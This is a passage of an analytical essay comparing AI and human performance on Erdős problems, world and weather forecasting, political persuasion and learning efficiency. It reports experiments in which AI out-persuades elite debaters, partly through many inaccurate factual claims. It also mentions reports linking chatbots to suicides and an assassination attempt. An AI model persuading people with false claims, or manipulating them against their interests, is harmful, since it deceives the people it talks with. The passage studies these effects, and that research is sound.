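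The number of solved conjectures has since grown quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Many of these solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The solutions do not count as benchmark scores because they did not come from attempts with the same fixed budget.

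One of the problems Astra solved is a question Erdős first asked in 1931: if every selection from n whole numbers has a different sum, how small can the largest number be? Powers of two always work, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 for n = 4, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and their largest number is only 7. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2^n as we like when n is large enough.

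### What the solutions show about human performance

Solving a problem that people left open shows that human performance on that problem could be exceeded. The evidence is stronger if people had tried hard to solve it. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. A solution to one of those may show only that nobody had spent much time on it. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures partly to avoid such problems, and most of them had received a great deal of attention over several decades.

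The ideas needed for a proof may also already exist, but be spread among people who each know only some of them. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results on open problems. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, discusses an OpenAI proof that begins where his own paper stopped. He thinks it uses techniques that specialists in other fields probably knew collectively. According to Scientific American, another of the company's proofs relies on an uncredited argument from a 2016 paper. An AI that has read most of mathematics can combine results that no single mathematician knows. This is an advantage over the best individual, but it comes from knowing more and doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning.

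The proof-checking software Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Adamczewski and Bloom note that much of mathematical research consists of finding the right question, which their benchmark does not measure.

These results do not compare people and machines at equal computation, although Astra costs less to run than one might expect. An H100 chip and its equipment cost $45,000, or about $1.30 an hour over four years of use, before electricity. At that rate, the $247 spent on the solution would buy 190 hours on the chip, which performs about as many operations per second as a brain. The $10,000 spent per solution when failed attempts are included would buy about 7,700 hours, equivalent to nearly four years of a mathematician's working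 time. The true figures could be several times higher or lower, because OpenAI's prices cover more than the cost of chips, chips rarely run at full speed, and newer chips do more computation per dollar.

Mathematicians have probably spent more than four working years on many of these conjectures. But the estimate leaves out training and the work of the mathematicians whose papers the model learned from. Some of the most impressive results also used far more hardware. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, for its announced solution of a problem about the equations for fluid flow. If each agent used about as much computation as a brain, the fair human baseline would be 10,000 mathematicians working on the problem at once, which nobody has tried.

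## Forecasting world events and the weather

Missing information limits how accurate a forecast can be, however well the forecaster reasons. Someone forecasting an election lacks some of the relevant information because many voters have yet to decide, whereas a mathematician proving a theorem already has all the information the proof requires. How much AI could improve on people at forecasting therefore depends on how close people already are to that limit.

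### The Brier score and irreducible error

Forecasters usually give probabilities, so a single forecast is rarely just right or wrong. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

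Suppose the event has a probability p. The forecaster then scores (1 − f)² with probability p and f² with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the irreducible error, which doesn't depend on the forecast. The term (f − p)² is the forecaster's own error, which is zero when f equals p. With p = 0.7, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21, and one who says 0.6 has 0.22. Being wrong by ten percentage points adds only 0.01 because the score squares the error.

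However, p depends on what the forecaster can know. Suppose 0.7 is the best estimate that anyone could make from public news of whether a government will lose a vote in parliament. A forecaster who has also spoken to the members might find that the probability is 0.95 in half of such cases and 0.45 in the other half. The average is still 0.7, but the expected score falls to

(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 2 = 0.1475

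This forecaster does much better than the "perfect" one who relied on the news. Someone who knew how every member would vote would score zero. A machine that reads thousands of local newspapers could therefore reduce error that looks irreducible to a person, even if it reasons no better than the person does.

The Brier score also makes some important differences look tiny. If a disaster has a probability of 0.1 per cent and a forecaster says 1 per cent, the mistake adds less than 0.0001 to the expected score, even though an insurer who relied on that forecast would charge ten times too much.

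### The prediction that AI will not do much better

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that high irreducible error limits how accurate forecasts can be, and that people are "essentially near that limit". They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools.

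They add that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. When forecasters are well calibrated, events to which they give an 80 per cent chance happen 80 per cent of the time. Someone who gives those events a 90 per cent chance has an expected score of 0.17, instead of the 0.16 they would get by saying 80 per cent. Forecasters could find and correct this habit with a spreadsheet of their past forecasts, so an AI that won only because it was better calibrated would hardly refute the prediction.

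*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the essay, objects that we can't tell how random the world is from what we currently understand. It gives the example of protein structure prediction, where human accuracy had levelled off at about 40 per cent before AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent. The example shows that a long plateau in human performance is weak evidence of a limit. Elections may still be less predictable than proteins, because a protein's sequence largely determines its shape, while an election result can depend on a scandal that hasn't happened yet.

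The reply also claims that evidence is already falsifying the forecasting prediction, because language models now forecast better than the median member of the public. But the prediction is about trained humans, so this result doesn't falsify it.

### AI and superforecasters on ForecastBench

The best-known trained forecasters are superforecasters, people with a consistently strong record in forecasting competitions. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared them with language models on questions whose answers nobody yet knew, so no model could have seen the answers in training. Its market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Its dataset questions, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 per cent, are generated from regularly updated figures.

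In July 2024, 39 superforecasters each received 20 questions from a set of 200. They worked alone for about the first half of a nine-day period and could then read and discuss one another's forecasts. For each question, Karger and colleagues took the median of the superforecasters' forecasts and, separately, the median of forecasts from 500 members of the public.

| Forecaster, 2024 | Brier score |
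|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 |
| Public | 0.121 |
| Best AI, shown the market or crowd forecast | 0.122 |
| Best AI, not shown it | 0.136 |

Karger and colleagues projected from the trend across models that a model trained with about 6.5e26 FLOP would match the superforecasters, with a plausible range from about 1e26 to nearly 1e29. The central figure is about 650 times the 1e24 FLOP that Davidson and Houlden use for thirty years of human learning.

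Superforecasters were still ahead of every model in autumn 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). In July 2026 the institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a p-value of 0.41 for the difference between superforecasters and the top system, made by Cassi AI. This means that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 41 per cent of the time. The institute says its results fit parity better than a clear AI lead.

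The leaderboard now uses a Brier Index, which adjusts for question difficulty and runs from 0 to 100. A perfect forecast scores 100 and an uninformed guess scores 50, according to Epoch AI. In early July, superforecasters still ranked first overall with 69.3, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. By 11 August, Cassi's system had 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters had 75.6, a difference of only about 0.005 in Brier score.

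The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and the AI systems are answering newer questions, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects to this and adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but its criticism of the old baseline is fair. Its claim that the superforecasters worked largely alone is less convincing, because the experiment included a group stage. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

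For the market questions, ForecastBench also shows forecasters a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that anyone who copied this price would get an index of about 70.9. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points higher than that, and Cassi's system scored 5.7 points higher. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did clearly better after Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons.

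Weaker systems depend heavily on the market price. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than always forecasting 50 per cent. Much of their apparent skill therefore came from the people and programs that had already traded on the question. Superforecasters also saw the prices, so seeing them gave Cassi's system no unfair advantage, but the market questions are still a poor measure of what either could achieve alone.

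### Tournaments between people and AI

Tournaments avoid the problem of an old human baseline because people and AI forecast the same events at the same time. Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran one between January and April 2026. It compared the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters with those of the ten best AI systems on 99 questions. The AI team's average score relative to the professionals was −1.25, where zero would mean equal performance. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been better. In the second quarter of 2025, shortly after Narayanan and Kapoor published their prediction, the AI team had scored −20.03.

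Individually, though, nine of the ten Pros ranked above every AI system on the same questions. The Pro team also outscored the AI team on 64 per cent of the questions, but when the AI team won, its margin was often larger. The AI team did better on questions that asked for a number and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, although some of these groups were small.

In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants. AI systems also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, and one season's ranking depends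 partly on luck. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibitions rather than strict head-to-head contests.

None of these results quite shows how the teams with tools that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind would perform. The Cup ranks individual entries. The spring tournament comes closer, because it combined ten professionals' forecasts, and in another round of the series the Pros could see and discuss one another's forecasts. But the spring tournament's questions also covered business, technology and sport, and it did not test a team with a specified set of simple tools. Choosing those tools would be difficult, because top human forecasters already use AI for research, and a team allowed to consult an AI as good as its opponent can't fall far behind that opponent.

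The prediction has therefore held so far, but the evidence for the explanation behind it is weak. AI would be level with people in 2026 whether both had reached the limit of what anyone can know or AI was still improving and just passing the human level. A few more years of similar scores would favour the first explanation.

### How much room is left

Disagreement between forecasters gives some evidence that people are below the ceiling. Suppose two forecasters with the same information say f and g. Averaging their forecasts improves on the mean of their two expected scores by exactly

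(f − g)² / 4

If one forecaster gives a probability of 60 per cent and another gives 80 per cent, the average of their forecasts has a squared error 0.01 lower than the mean of their individual errors, whatever the true probability. If the two are equally accurate on average, neither can be at the ceiling, because the average of their forecasts is better than both. This is one reason teams do well, but a gain of 0.01 is small compared with the irreducible error of 0.21 for an event with a probability of 70 per cent.

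Repeated mistakes in the same direction also show that better forecasts are possible. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI later announced a solution to one. Events with a 5 per cent probability do sometimes happen, so that miss alone is weak evidence of bias. A long series of underestimates suggests a bias that forecasters could correct, unless the same unexpected acceleration caused them all, in which case they amount to one mistake.

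Skill can also greatly affect how far ahead people can forecast. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, as described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters were clearly well below the best possible performance. Nobody knows whether a better forecaster could predict events 1,500 days ahead as reliably as superforecasters can 300 days ahead.

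Researchers can't measure the ceiling directly because they can't repeat a real event, such as an election, a thousand times to find the true chance of each outcome. Astral Codex Ten describes how the Forecasting Research Institute is trying to avoid this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can replay the game from the same saved position, count how often each outcome occurs, and change one thing to see its effect. This would give them p, so they could separate a forecaster's own error from the irreducible part. However, the ceiling for a game may be very different from the ceiling for politics.

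Such experiments could also test forecasts that are more useful for decisions, such as how a policy would affect crime. The experts Astral Codex Ten consulted thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these conditional questions. There is also little evidence of how well AI forecasts events several years ahead, because reliable AI forecasters are so new that not many of their long-term predictions can be checked yet.

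AI can use far less computation than human forecasters, even if it can't become much more accurate. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At $100 an hour, $10,000 pays for 100 hours of human work. At the earlier estimate of $1.30 an hour for an H100, five dollars would buy about as much computation as a brain performs in four hours. On these rough figures, the AI forecast uses about 1/25 as much computation, not counting training or the work of the journalists and traders whose information it uses.

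### Why the weather has a time limit

Physicists have a theory of why weather forecasts fail and roughly when, but they have no such theory for political forecasts. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across the reason in 1961, when he repeated part of a computer weather simulation and typed in 0.506 instead of the full value, 0.506127. The difference between the two runs doubled about every four simulated days, and in the second month they no longer resembled each other. This is consistent with the doubling rate, since twelve doublings take 48 days and turn an error of 0.000127 into one of 0.52.

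This is sensitivity to initial conditions, the defining feature of chaos. The equations contain no randomness, and two identical starting points would always lead to the same weather. But no one can measure the atmosphere exactly, and small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is e₀ and doubles every T days, it reaches a size E after

t = T × log₂(E / e₀) days

Suppose T is two days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate make e₀ a thousand times smaller, which allows about ten more doublings and extends the forecast by about 20 days. Measurements a million times more accurate extend it by about 40 days. The formula sets no fixed limit on how far ahead forecasts can reach, but each extra day requires measurements about 1.4 times as accurate.

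In 1969 Lorenz gave a reason to expect a fixed limit on how far ahead the weather can be forecast. Errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones, such as storm systems, and then spread to the larger features. More detailed measurements remove errors in the larger features, but the errors that remain in smaller ones grow so quickly that forecasts can reach only a little further ahead.

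A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an error in features half the size of the largest weather systems takes five days to spread to those systems. In one standard theory of turbulence, each halving of size shortens this time by a factor of 0.63. An error that starts in features a quarter of the largest size therefore takes 3.15 days to reach the half-size features and another five to reach the largest. If the process continues to ever smaller sizes, the total is

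5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + … = 13.5 days

If weather forecasters know everything except features smaller than 1/32 the size of the largest ones, they can predict about 12.2 days ahead. Measurements a thousand times finer would add only 1.3 days. A superintelligence with the same measurements would face the same limit.

Lorenz's argument for a time limit on forecasts works only if small motions in the atmosphere contain enough energy, and the limit depends on the size of the weather pattern. He estimated about an hour for cumulus clouds, a few days for storm systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues used detailed simulations to estimate that reducing the errors in a forecast's starting conditions to a tenth of today's level would extend forecasts of day-to-day weather by up to five days. Useful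 forecasts already reach about ten days, so this suggests a limit of around two weeks. The limit applies to the weather on particular days, so forecasters can still say in January that July will be warmer.

Jeffrey Heninger applied this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), a post for the research group AI Impacts. He argues that chaos limits how accurate some predictions can be, regardless of the predictor's intelligence. In a related post he gives the example of pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it bounces off a round bumper. Even if someone knows the starting position to within the width of an atom, about 1e-10 metres, twelve bounces increase the uncertainty to more than two centimetres, enough that the ball could be on either side of a bumper.

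Heninger's argument is sound for systems like these, but chaos limits a machine's predictions more than its success at a task. Chaos limits the machine less when it can adjust its actions along the way than when it must commit to all of them in advance. A player who can nudge the ball after every bounce doesn't need to know where the twelfth bounce would have sent it, and a shipping company can change a vessel's route as each new forecast arrives.

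### Less computation for the same forecast

The human baseline in weather forecasting is almost always a person with a computer. In 1922 the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described his attempt to forecast by hand. He spent about six weeks calculating six hours of change at two places, and the result was badly wrong. He estimated that 64,000 people would have to calculate just to keep pace with the world's weather. By Carlsmith's central estimate, their brains would perform about 5.5e25 operations while calculating ten days of weather.

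Modern physics models do the same kind of calculation on supercomputers. They divide the atmosphere into boxes and repeatedly calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. AI weather models are instead trained on decades of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours later. To forecast further ahead, they use each prediction to make the next.

*Learning Skillful Medium-Range Global Weather Forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) describes GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one of Google's AI chips. It was more accurate than the leading physics model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. At the chip's maximum speed of about 2.75e14 FLOP/s, a minute comes to 1.7e16 operations, which a brain performs in 17 seconds. Richardson's 64,000 people would have used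 about three billion times as many. Training took about four weeks on 32 chips, which is at most 2e22 operations, or roughly eight months for one brain.

The European centre began running its own AI model alongside its physics model in 2025, and says the AI model uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. Part of this saving comes from predicting less detail, because the AI model's grid points are about 28 kilometres apart and the physics model's are about 9. A physics model on the coarser grid would need about 30 times less computation, but would be less accurate. AI chips also perform more operations per unit of energy, so the saving in computation is smaller than the saving in energy.

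AI models still depend on physics models in other ways. GraphCast learned from a reconstruction of past weather that combined observations with a physics model, and its forecasts start from a similar estimate of current conditions. The one-minute forecast time does not include the computation needed to produce those estimates.

AI has improved the accuracy of weather forecasts much less than it has reduced the computation they need. The European centre reports that its AI model is up to 20 per cent more accurate on some measures. If errors double every two days, reducing them by 20 per cent extends a forecast by about 15 hours. This extra warning and the thousandfold saving in energy both make forecasting more effective, but warning time has a limit of about two weeks, while the energy saving has no such limit.

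### A test of the two-week limit

AI models have also given researchers a new way to test that ceiling. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), Vonich and Hakim asked how far ahead GraphCast could forecast from better starting conditions. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could calculate how a small change to each starting value would affect the forecast. They repeatedly adjusted the starting values to bring the forecast closer to the weather that followed. They did this for two forecasts a day throughout 2020.

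The adjusted forecasts had 86 per cent less error on average at ten days and remained useful for more than 30 days. Vonich and Hakim conclude that accurate starting conditions would allow useful forecasts far beyond two weeks.

No forecaster could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the starting values required knowing the later weather. With millions of values to adjust, the method can also cancel out GraphCast's faults instead of finding the true state of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim tested for this by giving the adjusted values to Pangu-Weather, an AI model made by Huawei. Its errors fell by at most 21 per cent, and the benefit peaked at four days. The adjustments therefore seem to have corrected some real errors in the starting conditions, but much of the improvement was specific to GraphCast.

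AI models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), Selz and Craig made very small changes to the starting conditions in Pangu-Weather, and the errors lacked the rapid early growth seen in detailed physics models. Lorenz's argument for a fixed limit is based on that growth, so results from a model that lacks it can't be used to refute the argument. A more convincing test would use starting conditions that forecasters could obtain without knowing the future, and would compare the forecasts with the weather that followed.

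## Persuasion

The limit on persuasion depends largely on the listener. Researchers usually ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. Someone who starts at 70 can move up by at most 30 points, and someone whom no argument would convince won't move at all. The ceiling is the largest average shift that any persuader could achieve, so it varies with the audience and the subject. Nobody knows how high it is.

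Audiences can respond very differently to similar chatbots. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments in which chatbots moved supporters of Donald Trump almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris, and others moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. David Rand, a senior author on the studies, suggested that further work could investigate the "upper limit" on how far AI can change people's minds.

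### The self-interest condition

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor apply their argument about irreducible error to both forecasting and persuasion. They predict that "AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. As with forecasting, the humans may work in teams and use simple automated tools. Narayanan and Kapoor add that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human limitations such as limited patience.

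The self-interest condition excludes most experiments, because people lose nothing by telling a researcher that they now favour a higher pension age. Narayanan and Kapoor cite *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* as an example. Some of its tests only measured whether participants believed a claim. In others, the AI tried to persuade them to donate a £20 bonus to charity, but people often donate to charity anyway. An AI that does well in such tests may still be unable to persuade someone to hand over their savings or help with a crime.

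*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. People who act against their own interest have often been deceived, as in fraud, and researchers can't easily defraud participants to test whether AI or humans are better at it.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

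*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with more skilled people than most earlier studies had. Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants talked with a person or a language model, without being told which, and the persuader argued for one of ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

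All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The other two groups were ordinary members of the public and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

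The table shows how many points each group moved participants, compared with a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
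| Best of the tournament | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The AI moved people by about 13 points, roughly one and a half times as far as the debaters did. Later, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose by 1.0 point (−0.5 to 2.5), which may be due to chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger (2.5 to 5.7).

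None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. People within each group differed little, with a typical standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so the AI's lead over the debaters was more than six standard deviations. They can't have been similar because they were all close to the limit of persuasion, since the AI did much better in the same kind of conversation.

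In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. According to the June 2026 version of the paper, compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 17.2 pence (11.3 to 23.1) and the canvassers increased it by 6.4 pence (0.0 to 12.8). The difference was 10.8 pence (6.4 to 15.1), which a revision that autumn changed to 14.7 pence.

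Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again in September 2026, typically four and a half to ten months after the conversations. The changes in attitude had shrunk substantially, whether the persuader was an AI or a person. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1, the conversations no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

### How far this tests the prediction

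The donation experiment comes closest to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because participants gave up real money. But the prediction could still be right, since giving up money isn't necessarily against a person's interest. A pound is also very little to lose, and many donors are glad to have helped.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their view on the claim that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion, but the experiments weaken that claim. The debaters and canvassers were clearly well below the limit in these conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor would need to explain why people would be closer to it when the listener has more to lose. Perhaps listeners then resist so strongly that every persuader nearly always fails, which would leave little room for AI to do better.

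A more direct test could compare how well AI and experienced salespeople persuade participants to take £5 instead of £8, when nobody would benefit from that choice. Honest arguments would probably fail, so the test would mostly measure deception.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* claims that evidence is already falsifying the prediction. It cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates when it could tailor its arguments to the listener. However, people can change their minds in a debate without acting against their own interest. The paper also mentions reports that link chatbots to several suicides and to a man's attempt to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. If the chatbots did persuade these people, they got them to act clearly against their own interest. But people have also talked others into suicide and murder, so such cases don't show that AI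 is better at persuasion than a trained human.

### Model size, training and facts

In an earlier study, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) used 24 language models to write 720 messages on American political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people. Persuasiveness grew roughly with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in size added about the same amount. The best models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth as large. Their small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, and a model that already does both reliably has little more to gain this way.

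Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied conversations instead of single messages, with 76,977 people in the UK, 707 political issues and 17 models. They estimated that a model ten times larger than the largest at the time would be 1.59 points more persuasive, and that one a hundred times larger would be 3.19 points more persuasive. But two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.50 points because of post-training, the training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

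If each tenfold increase in size adds 1.59 points, a model would have to be about 160 times larger to gain 3.50 points from size alone. If both versions of GPT-4o were the same size, as their shared name suggests, better training produced that 3.50-point gain with no more computation per word. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, also reports that some kinds of post-training let a small model match or outperform a much larger one.

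The models also changed people's views more when told to provide many facts (nearly 11 points) than when simply told to be persuasive (about 8), according to a Smithsonian magazine article republished by Brewminate. For comparison, professionally produced video advertisements shift opinions on policy by about 4.5 points, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. Tailoring the arguments to the listener helped less than model size, post-training or facts.

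Many of the models' factual claims were wrong. Investor.bg's *AI Bots Have Become Frighteningly Good at Political Propaganda*, based on a Bloomberg column, says the models made about 25 claims in a ten-minute conversation. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it was told to focus on information. At 62 per cent accuracy, nine or ten of the 25 claims would be false. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less so.

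### Equal time and equal length

In the 2026 experiments, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. At that pace, they would have needed more than eight minutes to write a reply as long as the AI's.

Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested an AI that wrote about 51 words per reply and waited about 92 seconds before sending each one. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6). It also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation, down from about 37. Participants rated its arguments weaker and said they learned less from it, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about half as much.

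This suggests that the AI's lead came from the number of its arguments rather than their quality. The debaters may even have used each claim better. Coaching increased their number of claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, so they must have made four or five, yet they matched an AI that made 12.

However, the limited AI may not have been at its best, since it still had instructions to persuade by giving information, which probably suits long replies better than short ones. The debaters were also at a disadvantage, because they couldn't paste in text or type while waiting for a reply. They could have answered much faster with a file of prepared paragraphs, and such a file seems well within the simple tools that Narayanan and Kapoor allow.

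Human slowness seems to explain most or all of the AI's lead in written persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor might regard slow typing as a minor limitation, like limited patience, but they also argue that human slowness is irrelevant to most tasks.

The AI's speed also counts as a gain at equal computation if it comes from using fewer operations. Carlsmith's central estimate implies that a brain performs about 8e17 operations in 14 minutes. Companies don't publish the sizes of their best models, but suppose a model uses between 100 billion and a trillion parameters for each word or part of a word. If it reads and writes about 5,000 of these in a conversation, at two operations per parameter, it needs 1e15 to 1e16 operations. That is about a hundred to a thousand times fewer than the debater's brain, not counting training. Even the limited AI, which only tied with the coached debaters, therefore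 probably used computation far more efficiently than they did.

An AI can't keep becoming more persuasive by writing more, because the other person has to read it. At 240 words a minute, six or seven replies of 294 words take seven to nine minutes to read, so even a person who read for all of a 14-minute conversation would get through less than twice as many words. The difference between the limited and unlimited AI suggests that each doubling in the number of claims adds about 2.6 points, so filling all the available time might add another two. In a spoken conversation, the AI would lose much of its advantage, since it would have to talk at a speed that people can follow.

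To do much better in the same time, an AI would have to make each word more persuasive. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) suggest that AI could write many candidate replies and send the most persuasive one. On the figures above, a machine with as much computation as a brain could write at least a hundred drafts of every reply. The benefit would depend on how well it could predict the listener's reaction. Burtell and Woodside also point out that AI never gets tired of talking, but that would give it little advantage in a 14-minute conversation.

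### Getting people to listen

The evidence for AI's lead over experts includes many conversations but comes from one team, although that team found the lead with several different groups of people. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a 2025 meta-analysis of seven earlier studies, which found that AI and humans were about equally persuasive on average. The results varied widely, depending partly on the model and on whether it held a conversation or wrote a single message. The newer experiments used more recent models in live conversations, which may explain why AI did better in them.

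A greater problem is that the participants had agreed to talk and were paid for it. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain made this criticism of the 2025 experiments, adding that they took place only in the UK and that real campaigns do not brief people or ask for their consent first.

Tadepalli argues that AI has had little persuasive effect outside such studies. He notes that Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising in the 2026 American midterm elections but did worse than the polls predicted. This is weak evidence, because advertisements work differently from conversations and polls can be wrong for many reasons. He also points to foreign propaganda campaigns that used ChatGPT and reached almost nobody, but successful campaigns might be harder to discover.

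His best evidence is that when one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7 per cent replied. Huxiu's *AI Persuades by Flooding You, Not by Understanding You* (2026), a commentary on a news feature in the journal *Science*, similarly reports that 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

If 1.7 per cent of voters reply and each moves by 13 points, the average shift among everyone the campaign contacted is about 0.22 points. A human canvasser who was only as persuasive as the debaters but got replies from 3 per cent of voters would produce an average shift of 0.25 points.

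## Learning from data, and the estimate of four to ten orders of magnitude

Most of the comparisons so far concern how well people and machines perform after they have learned a task. In their 2025 paper on AI that automates AI research, Davidson and Houlden instead ask how efficiently a system could learn. They estimate that the best possible learner would be 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficient than the human brain. They start from 1e24 FLOP for thirty years of human learning and list seven ways a learner could make better use of that computation.

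### Doing more with the same, or the same with less

A learner ten thousand times as efficient as a person could reach an expert's ability with 1e20 FLOP instead of 1e24. It could also use the full 1e24 FLOP and become as capable as a person would if human learning could continue to 1e28 FLOP. Davidson and Houlden call the limit on matching human ability with less computation "downwards" and the limit on exceeding it with the same computation "upwards". Their range of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude is for the upward limit.

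They think the downward limit could be much closer, because learning an expert's skills must take some minimum number of operations. They point out that nobody could train a human-level AI with the computation GPT-4 uses to produce one word or part of a word. Four orders of magnitude below 1e24 is 1e20 FLOP, which a brain performs in about 28 hours. Ten orders below is 1e14 FLOP, which a brain performs in a tenth of a second, and no method could plausibly teach a whole profession with so little computation.

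The upper limit has no such floor, but it is harder to check. A gain of ten orders of magnitude would make a machine as capable as a person who had learned with 1e34 FLOP, such as someone with a brain 100,000 times as large who had studied for three million years. Nobody can observe such a person, so nobody knows how much more capable they would be.

### The seven factors

| Factor | Possible gain | Orders of magnitude | Reason |
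|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | 10–100,000 | 1–5 | People don't live long enough to train such a large brain fully |
| Relevance | 3–10 | 0.5–1 | Experts spend little of their lives studying their field |
| Data quality | 3–300 | 0.5–2.5 | Most teaching material is far from the best possible |
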